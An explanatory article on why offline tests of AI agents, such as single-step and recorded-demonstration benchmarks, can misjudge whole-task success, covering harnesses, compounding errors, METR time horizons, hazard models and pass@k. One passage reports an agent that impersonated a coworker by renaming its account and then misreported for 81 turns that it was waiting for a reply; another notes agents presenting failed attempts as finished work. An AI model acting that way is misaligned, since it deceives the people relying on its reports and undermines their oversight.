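# Why offline capability scores can overstate the end-to-end success of AI agents

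## What offline tests and end-to-end tests of AI agents measure

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a website, a phone or a codebase, and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Some tests measure end-to-end success, which is whether the agent completes a whole task, judged by the final result. Many others cover only part of a task, such as finding a button in a screenshot, filling in the inputs of a software tool, or choosing the next click in a recording of somebody else's session. For agents that operate screens, *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) described tests of single steps as the larger body of work. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but their results may not predict success on whole tasks, because in a whole task the agent's own actions change what it meets next, a failed attempt may not be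 repeatable, and someone may be trying to stop the agent.

### Agents and harnesses

A language model only produces text, so to act it needs software that turns its text into clicks or commands and brings back the results. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of such software, describes how such agents usually work: the model decides what to do, uses a tool, looks at what came back, and repeats the cycle. Developers call the software that surrounds this cycle the harness. It includes the agent's tools and memory, its standing instructions, and the rules for when to retry or stop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming agents, each pair a model with a harness.

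In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) define the harness to exclude the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the environment in which the agent acts. They divide the harness into eight components, all of which an agent needs to book a restaurant. The harness breaks the job into steps and decides when to stop, keeps earlier pages in the model's view, and converts "click Search" into an actual click. It carries standing instructions, such as to avoid restaurants that charge a deposit. It blocks access to the user's other files and decides whether the agent may submit a phone number without approval. It also checks the confirmation page and reloads a page that failed to load. Gertler and colleagues concede that the boundary between model and harness is not perfectly sharp, because developers train some models with a particular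 harness in mind.

A score therefore measures a model and a harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, makes the same point and distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, the software that assigns the tasks, records the attempts and grades them. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call to the model with no outside action as the degenerate case of an agent. Many tests of individual abilities measure this case.

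### A ten-step booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two at an Italian restaurant in the old town, on Friday at 7 pm. A person demonstrates the task on a booking website while a program saves the page at every step:

1. Type "old town" into the location box.
2. Choose Friday in the calendar.
3. Choose 7 pm.
4. Set the party size to two.
5. Press "Search".
6. Tick "Italian" in the cuisine menu at the side of the page.
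7. Open the page of the first restaurant in the list.
8. Select the 7 pm table.
9. Type the user's phone number.
10. Press "Confirm".

Evaluators can score an agent on this task in four settings, which differ mainly in what responds when the agent acts.

### Component tests

A component score measures one ability in isolation, such as perception, tool calling, planning or knowledge. To test perception, an evaluator might show the agent the saved search page, ask where the calendar is, and compare the answer with the calendar's true position. ScreenSpot, which *D-GARA* (2025) gives as an example of this type of test, has agents locate elements in still screenshots. In TaskBench, which tests planning, the model lays out all the tool calls for a request in advance and gets no feedback from running any of them, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*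 (2026).

In an offline test, nothing responds to the agent, and success means matching an answer key. These tests cost little to run, every model gets the same questions, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Tests of individual components also help to locate faults. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) point out in *MobiBench* that when a phone agent fails, the cause may be the software that reads the screen, the wording of the instructions or the model itself, and a single score for the whole task does not show which.

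In the booking task, an agent may find the calendar every time and still choose the wrong Friday. The perception test would not detect this mistake, because the evaluator has already opened the right page and told the agent what to look for.

### Recorded steps

Tests on recorded steps come closer to the task. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired crowdworkers to demonstrate tasks on real websites and kept 2,350 demonstrations from 137 sites, with a snapshot of the page at each step. The agent receives the task, the saved page and the list of earlier actions, and must predict which element to use next and whether to click it, type in it or select an option from it.

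The agent sees the next saved page no matter what it answered. Im and colleagues, who also test on recordings, state that they update the agent's history as if it had taken the recorded action. A mistake at step 2 therefore has no effect on step 3, where the correct date is already in place.

This procedure produces two scores. The step match rate is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the recording. The strict whole-task score is 1 if every step matches and 0 otherwise. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) called the strict score stringent because it leaves the agent no room to explore or correct an error, and they focused on the step measures in their offline tests.

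Suppose an agent matches the booking demonstration at every step except step 6, where it presses an "Italian" button above the results instead of ticking "Italian" in the side menu. Both actions produce the same list of restaurants. The agent's step match rate is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its strict whole-task score is zero, even though it would have gone on to book the table on the real website.

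Several groups have tried to remove this unfairness. *OpenCUA* (2025) accepts more than one correct action at a step. Im and colleagues have annotators add the valid alternatives to each screen of a recording. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, merges several demonstrations of a task into a graph of screens and counts the task as a success if the agent's actions lead to the final screen. Any of these methods could give the agent full marks at step 6 if somebody had thought of the button or used it in a demonstration.

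Recordings still have practical advantages. People without technical training can make them by doing the task once, every agent sees the same pages, and testing has no real-world effects, such as a false restaurant booking. *ElderBench* added its recorded set to avoid problems with account states, changing content and logins on real phones.

But preparing a recording also removes difficulties. Deng and colleagues cut actions that only closed pop-up windows, so that tasks would start and end at consistent points. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) crops each recorded page to a window that always contains the correct element, so the agent doesn't have to scroll to find it. However, one of its analyses counts a step as a failure if the window cannot show the correct element.

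Component tests on fixed questions and tests on recorded steps are both offline tests: the agent's answer does not change what it sees next.

### Sandboxes

In a sandbox test, the agent works in a controlled copy of an environment that responds to its actions. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working websites for shopping, forum discussion, software collaboration and content management, and ran them on their own machines. If an agent in a sandbox wrongly chooses Saturday at step 2 of the booking, the search at step 5 returns tables for Saturday. The booking then fails unless the agent notices the error and undoes it.

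In an end-to-end test, success depends on the final state of the site. Anthropic judges a reservation task by whether the reservation exists in the database, not by whether the agent says it made one. A program can check for a record with the right restaurant, day, time and party size. The route to that record does not matter, so the agent that pressed the other "Italian" button passes.

Evaluators build copies of real applications mostly to control the test conditions. *OS-Omni* (2026) includes 18 purpose-built applications because the real ones need user accounts, payments and live data from other companies, or do not run on every operating system. Each application starts from the same stored data. Applications that depend on dates use a fixed date, so "next Friday" is the same day in every run. The evaluator can also inspect whatever the agent changed.

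A sandboxed copy of a website gives testers control, but it takes work to build and loses some realism. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *An Illusion of Progress?* that modern websites are hard to replicate, which limits how many different ones a sandbox can offer. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticize sandboxes as unrealistically clean, without the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays that their own generated websites include.

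Some tests fall between a sandbox and real-world use. WorkArena, a test of office tasks, runs on the real ServiceNow business platform. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) classes it as realistic but not sandboxed, because evaluators cannot reset it to an exact earlier state.

### Live environments

A live test runs the agent in the real environment, such as a public website or a working codebase, in whatever condition it is in that day. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists features that are common on real sites but often missing from copies: elaborate date pickers, pages that load more content as the user scrolls, and banners that cover the page. The main reason to test live is to expose the agent to these features.

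A second agent might match all ten recorded steps of the booking, earning 100% on both offline scores, and still fail on the live site. Just before step 6, a box offering a discount for joining a mailing list opens over the search results. The agent clicks where the cuisine menu should be, and nothing happens. It repeats the click until it reaches the harness's step limit. The run counts as a failure because no reservation exists. The same agent would have passed on a sandbox copy of the site without the box.

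| Test | Agent that uses the other "Italian" button | Agent that cannot handle the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Step match rate | 90% | 100% |
| Strict offline whole-task score | Fail | Pass |
| Sandbox without pop-ups | Pass | Pass |
| Live website | Pass | Fail |

Grading is harder on a live site because the evaluator usually cannot read the company's database. *WebCanvas* (2024) checks whether the agent reached certain intermediate states, regardless of which actions it took to get there. Other evaluators have a human or a second AI model judge the record of the run.

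Safety is another difficulty, because a booking agent that succeeds in a test makes a real reservation that nobody will use. Zheng and colleagues kept to tasks that needed no login and had a person watch for actions such as placing an order. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this precaution. A person first completes the task and identifies the final network request, the one that would commit the order or reservation. When an agent later sends a matching request, the test software copies its contents and blocks it, and an AI judge compares what the agent was about to submit with the human reference. The test still omits part of the task, because the request never reaches the restaurant's server, which might have replied that someone else had just taken the table. *ClawBench* also leaves out tasks that require a code sent to a phone or a real payment that the software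 cannot safely block.

Live results are also hard to repeat. Akkil and colleagues observe that a site may look different depending on the visitor's country or the time of day, and that tasks go out of date when a company changes its pages.

Researchers use different names for these settings. Akkil and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both call sandboxes "offline", while the survey of agent environments classifies the sandbox sites of Zhou and colleagues as "online". When comparing two published scores, it is safer to check what responded to the agent's actions than to rely on the label.

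### Which way the gap runs

Offline scores err in opposite directions for the two booking agents. They overstate what an agent can do when the saved pages leave out the real site's obstacles and the consequences of the agent's mistakes. They understate it when the answer key accepts only one of several valid routes, or when the scoring allows no recovery, which means noticing an error and correcting it before the task fails. A single test can overstate ability on some tasks and understate it on others, and these errors may partly cancel in the average. A 90% step match rate also doesn't mean a 90% chance of getting the table, since errors at single steps can multiply over a whole task.

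### Rank, level and forecast

People who say that a test "predicts" real performance may mean that it ranks models correctly, so that the model with the higher score also completes more tasks. They may mean that its scores match completion rates, so that a model scoring 60% completes about 60% of the same tasks. Or they may mean that it forecasts how often the agent will succeed on the tasks users bring to it in deployment.

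If three agents have step match rates of 90%, 80% and 70% and complete 60, 50 and 40 of the same hundred bookings on live sites, the offline test ranks them correctly but overstates each agent's success rate by 30 percentage points. If two agents instead score 50% and 60% offline but complete 60% and 50% of the tasks, the offline test gets their average success rate right but ranks them in the wrong order.

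Even if a test measures an agent's success rate correctly, that rate may not predict how often the agent will succeed in use. The hundred test bookings may all be tables for two, while users ask for parties of twelve or for restaurants that require a deposit. The company may also ship the agent in a different harness, with a tighter limit on steps or with a person who steps in when the agent gets stuck. The success rate in use could then be well below 60%, or above it.

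Xue and colleagues check separately whether an AI judge of web agents agrees with humans on the verdict for each run, the agents' success rates, and the ranking of the agents. A judge that wrongly passes five runs and wrongly fails five others makes ten mistakes but still gives the correct success rate.

Someone choosing between two models may need only their ranking, which evaluators can check by scoring several models in both offline and end-to-end tests. Someone deciding whether to let an agent book tables unsupervised needs to know at least the agent's level of success, and checking that requires the same tasks in both kinds of test. A developer whose safeguards depend on a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes mandatory) needs something close to a forecast, which requires records from actual use. Anthropic warns that automated tests can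 create false confidence when they do not match how people use an agent, but it also notes that monitoring of live systems lacks a ground truth for grading. For example, a log may record that the agent pressed "Confirm" but not whether the user got the table they wanted.

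## How success at single steps adds up over a whole task

The simplest way to forecast an agent's success on a whole task from its step score is to multiply the probabilities of success at each step. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. At 95% per step, it completes 60% of ten-step tasks, such as the restaurant booking, and 8% of fifty-step tasks.

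When some steps are harder than others, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the individual steps' success rates, and using the average rate for every step can overstate it. Suppose an agent books a restaurant table in ten steps. It gets nine of them right 99% of the time but picks the right Friday only half the time, so its average success rate per step is 94%. If every step had that average rate, the agent would book the table 54% of the time, but it actually does so only 46% of the time.

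Solving the same equation for n gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) expresses this length as H = ln s / ln p, where H is the number of steps and s is the chosen success rate.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
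| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can handle. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn that short tests can make progress seem slower than it is. A step score may overstate how well an agent does on long tasks while understating how much it improves on its predecessor.

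The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

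Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the models had to read. To isolate the rest, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, performed well with a long, error-free record but still did worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because training teaches models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

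Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Agents built on reasoning models may therefore be less affected than the main experiment suggests. Deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that answered directly, so the effect also depends on the harness.

### Recovery

An agent on a website can often go back and correct a mistake, whereas a mistake in a running total makes the later totals wrong too. If the agent notices and fully repairs a share r of its errors, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and r at 80%, that rate rises to 99%, and the agent completes fifty-step tasks 60% of the time instead of 8%.

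A test on recorded steps measures how often an agent gets a step right (p) but not how often it recovers from a mistake (r), so it can rank agents in the wrong order. An agent that gets 97% of steps right but never repairs a mistake completes 22% of fifty-step tasks, far fewer than an agent that gets 95% right and recovers well.

A single value of r is a simplification. In the booking example, the agent can fix a wrong date shown on the results page with a click or two, but if it doesn't fix the date before clicking "Confirm", it may have to cancel the booking. Repairs also use up steps, which matters if the harness sets a limit. After an error, the agent may also be on a page unlike any in the test data (distribution shift), where it may be worse both at acting and at noticing mistakes.

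In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how errors persist in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They had Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and record where the error arose and what followed. The median error arose 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

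Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent changed its account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Nobody can calculate r from these runs, because the sample leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have repaired many errors. But the study suggests that visible evidence of an error is not enough for recovery. Outside feedback still seems to help. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without such feedback.

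### Errors that cluster

The p^n formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 91% on the other half. Its average is 95%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 8% of fifty-step tasks. It actually completes 60% of the easier half and 1% of the harder half, or about 31% overall. The agent completes more tasks when its errors are concentrated in fewer of them, because further errors in a task that has already failed make no difference.

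Self-conditioning also makes errors cluster within a run. Later mistakes make no difference if the first one has already made the task fail, but if the agent could still repair it, self-conditioning makes the rest of the task harder. Offline tests don't measure this effect when the agent's history contains the recorded actions instead of its own mistakes.

Two benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of how these effects balance out. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models with publicly available weights on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. With a standard harness, the models completed on average 76% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60% of those that take 5 to 30 minutes, 51% of those that take 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% of longer ones.

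Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than geometrically, that is, faster than p^n predicts, but for eight of their ten models it fell more slowly. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B, one of their examples, completed 76% of the shortest tasks, so the formula predicts 33% for the longer ones, and the model completed only 22%. The same calculation predicts 30% for Mistral Small 3.2, which completed 63%. Four is also a low multiple for the difference in length, and a higher one would make the predictions even lower.

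Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster declines to errors that lead to further errors. But clustering alone tends to raise the share of completed tasks above p^n, as in the example of the two halves. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks contained harder steps. Consistent with this, GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest.

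The time a task takes a person is also only a rough guide to how many steps it has. In the same benchmark, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of that length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

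In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) counted tool calls instead. They tested 24 models on 750 tasks that used outside services such as databases and file stores, and counted a task as solved only if the agent completed it in all three attempts. The models solved 39% of tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more. For the longest tasks, this decline is also slower than geometric. The formula would predict less than 10% for them even if they had all needed exactly five tools and the shortest tasks had all needed two.

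Multiplying step scores is therefore a useful warning that agents may fail at long tasks, but it predicts their success rate poorly. The estimate can be too low when agents recover from errors or when errors cluster on certain tasks, and too high when long tasks contain harder steps.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not by the number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

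To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked a valid set of human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

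A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

In 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. With few hard tasks left, the results also depend more on the choice of statistical model. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in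 the curve fitting had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgment than at programming. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

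The same proportional increase in time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

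### Half-lives and hazard rates

A user can't work out from a 50% horizon alone how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires a theory of how success declines as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, in which the hazard rate is constant. Under this model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom does of decaying. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a two-hour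 half-life completes half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks.

This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, so the ratio between any two horizons is fixed. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

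People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard implies. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, for which a constant hazard implies 6%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also noted that the group might have mixed people of different ability.

Ord changed his mind about the agents in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He drew on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/b)^c), where b sets the time scale and c the shape. The hazard is constant if c is 1, falls as the task goes on if c is below 1, and rises if c is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of c were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and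 about 0.37 for people.

For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the two curves predict these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull curve with c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |

The choice of curve matters far more at high success rates. The agent's 99% horizon is 1.7 minutes if the hazard is constant but about six seconds on the Weibull curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and puts the 99% horizon about twenty times higher. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right, so the 99% horizons that much useful work requires are very uncertain.

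### What repeated runs add

In the revision, Ord treats the curve as a record of what happens during a task. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve cannot support that reading, because each point comes from different tasks. METR never observes the same task at several lengths.

Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. The agent completes 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, and nearly all of its four-hour successes come from the easier half. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would complete only 20% of four-hour tasks, the square of 45%. An analyst who fitted a single curve to these results would conclude that the hazard falls during a task, even though it is constant within each one. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

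Zhao proves a general version for a model in which each task multiplies the hazard by its own constant. If a Weibull curve with c = 0.6 fits the results across tasks, 0.6 is only a lower limit for c within tasks, which could also be 1 or 2. The curve therefore does not show whether the risk falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works.

Running the same task twice can show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. To succeed in both runs, the agent has to survive the task's hazard twice. If the hazard is constant, one run of a similar task that is twice as long carries the same total risk, so the agent should succeed twice on one-hour tasks about as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, a single longer run reaches that total risk before two hours, at about 1.4 hours if c is 2. If the hazard falls, it takes more than two hours, about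 3.2 if c is 0.6.

The comparison assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that evaluators did not choose which tasks to repeat based on how the agent did on them. It also assumes that METR's curve has the right shape and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Zhao states that these assumptions cannot be verified from METR's data. Some violations would bias the result in a known direction. For example, if a server fault ruins several runs launched together, their results will be more alike than they should be, and the hazard will falsely appear to rise. To guard against this, Zhao also compared runs from different batches.

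On METR's public data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set of tasks, the comparison across batches pointed to a rising hazard for all of the five most capable models. In Time Horizon 1.1, it did so for three of the five models Zhao could compare this way. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

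Even a clear rise could have two explanations. The risk might grow as the agent works, for example because errors build up. Or tasks that take people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an AI model. Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by running shorter and longer versions of the same task. Sinha and colleagues did something similar with the running-total task and found that accuracy declined from turn to turn, but that task is far simpler than the software work in METR's suite.

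### One success in k, or k in a row

The right measure for repeated runs depends on whether a user needs the agent to succeed once or every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.3, pass@5 is 83% and pass^5 is 0.2%.

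These figures assume that every task has the same 30% chance of success. An agent would also average 30% if it always completed 30% of the tasks and never completed the rest. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would then both be 30%, because retrying would never change the outcome.

Real agents fall in between. METR examined GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table assumes a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks.

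| How success is spread over tasks | One attempt | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 30% chance | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 30% always solved, 70% never | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Every task has a 50% chance | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third always solved, a third never, a third at 50% | 50% | 66% | 34% |

An evaluator who knew only the 50% average and assumed that attempts were independent would greatly overestimate the benefit of retries and underestimate the agent's consistency. The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same METR task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent given the length of the task, the figure would be about 60%.

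In the benchmark of Kamiński and colleagues, the strongest models solved about half the tasks in all three attempts, and their single-attempt scores were only seven or eight points higher. If they had had the same 58% chance of solving every task, they would have solved just 20% of the tasks three times in a row. The tasks that no model solved made up 31% of the benchmark, and some of them were faulty. The researchers had built each task from a recorded solution, but 104 of the 750 tasks failed a check against that solution, and these were about four times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model. Retrying cannot fix a faulty task, so pass@k may understate an agent's ability on such tasks.

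The same clustering makes long runs of successes more common than p^k suggests, but agents still need easier tasks to achieve such runs as reliably as a single success. Zhao cites a fit by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría to METR's data in which the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one success. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard were constant.

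Pass@k suits work where someone can see that an attempt failed, undo its effects and easily try again. A programmer with a good set of tests can have an agent write five versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. The single-attempt score then understates what the agent can deliver. If nobody can tell which version works, the programmer has to pick one blindly, and it is no more likely to work than a single attempt.

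Most checks are imperfect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, recognizes 80% of its failures, and retries up to four times after a failure that it recognizes. It ends with a correct result 64% of the time, compared with 83% if it recognized every failure. In another 30% of cases, it presents a failed attempt as finished work. An evaluator who scores pass@5 with an answer key would report the 83% and miss this problem, because the key identifies every failure.

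Some failures also have effects that a retry doesn't undo. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't reverse its actions in outside systems, and that the restored agent may repeat them, including payments. If a booking agent reserves a table and then starts again, the user could end up with two reservations. Someone attacking a computer network may need only one success, which would make pass@k the right measure, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

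Pass^k fits work in which people rely on the agent repeatedly and each failure causes serious problems. If an agent handles a restaurant's reservations, one double booking on a Friday night is a problem no matter how many other bookings went well. The success rate of a single attempt is the relevant figure for someone who wants one table on one evening and won't check the result.

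## Why an agent's own actions take it outside the test data

A test on recorded steps puts the agent back on the demonstrator's path after every answer, but in a real task the agent continues from wherever its last action took it. A booking agent that chooses the wrong date may reach pages the demonstrator never saw, such as a notice that the restaurant is closed or a form for cancelling a reservation. The situations an agent meets when it acts can therefore differ from those in the test data, a difference known as distribution shift.

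The shift affects the agent's own history as well as the website. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* that a language model reads all its earlier actions and reasoning before it chooses the next action. They compared the histories of programming agents with those of the stronger model the agents had learned to imitate, after converting each history into a list of numbers that represents its content. The two sets of histories grew less alike as the task went on.

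### The T²e bound

The classical analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learned to steer a kart in a racing game. Suppose such a program chooses the wrong action in a share e of the situations that the expert meets, and that each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every moment the kart is off the track. Over T steps, the program's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²e. The argument has four steps:

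1. Until its first mistake, the program has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations that the expert meets. Its chance of making the first mistake at a given step is at most its error rate at that step in the recordings, which averages e.
2. Over T steps, its chance of making any mistake is therefore at most Te.
3. After a mistake, the program may be in unfamiliar situations, where its score on the recordings guarantees nothing. In the worst case, it pays the full cost at every remaining step, or at most T in total.
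4. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its greatest possible cost gives Te × T, or T²e.

With an error rate of 1%, the expected number of steps off course depends heavily on what happens after a mistake:

| Steps in the task | If the program repairs every mistake at once | If it never repairs a mistake | Upper bound (T²e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

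Some problems do show quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In a recorded test, the program always receives the correct previous item, so with an error rate of 1% it makes an average of one mistake per hundred items. If it has to work from its own previous answer, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in a hundred items.

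The quadratic bound applies to costs that accumulate at every step, whereas a restaurant booking either succeeds or fails. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a bound that covers both cases. The loss is of order R × T × e, where R is the largest total payoff for the task. If every step can earn 1, R equals T and the loss is quadratic in T. If the only payoff is 1 for a completed task, the chance of failure is of order Te, which is close to 1 − p^n when errors are rare. Because p^n already counts every mistake as fatal, distribution shift lowers the success rate in pass/fail tasks mainly by making recovery less likely.

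### When the cost grows only linearly

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound of uTe, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost of the remaining task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is constant, this bound grows in proportion to T. To see why it holds, we can start with the expert in control and hand the steps to the program one at a time. Each handover adds to the cost only when the program errs, and then by at most u, so T handovers add at most uTe.

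If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The linear bound also uses a different error rate. Here, e is the program's error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, and recordings of the expert do not contain those situations. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, that comparing a planned route with a recorded one often fails to measure recovery from the planner's own mistakes.

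Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") to supply the missing situations. The program acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the program reached, and the algorithm adds these answers to the training data for the next round. Under suitable conditions, the penalty the resulting program accumulates grows linearly with the length of the task.

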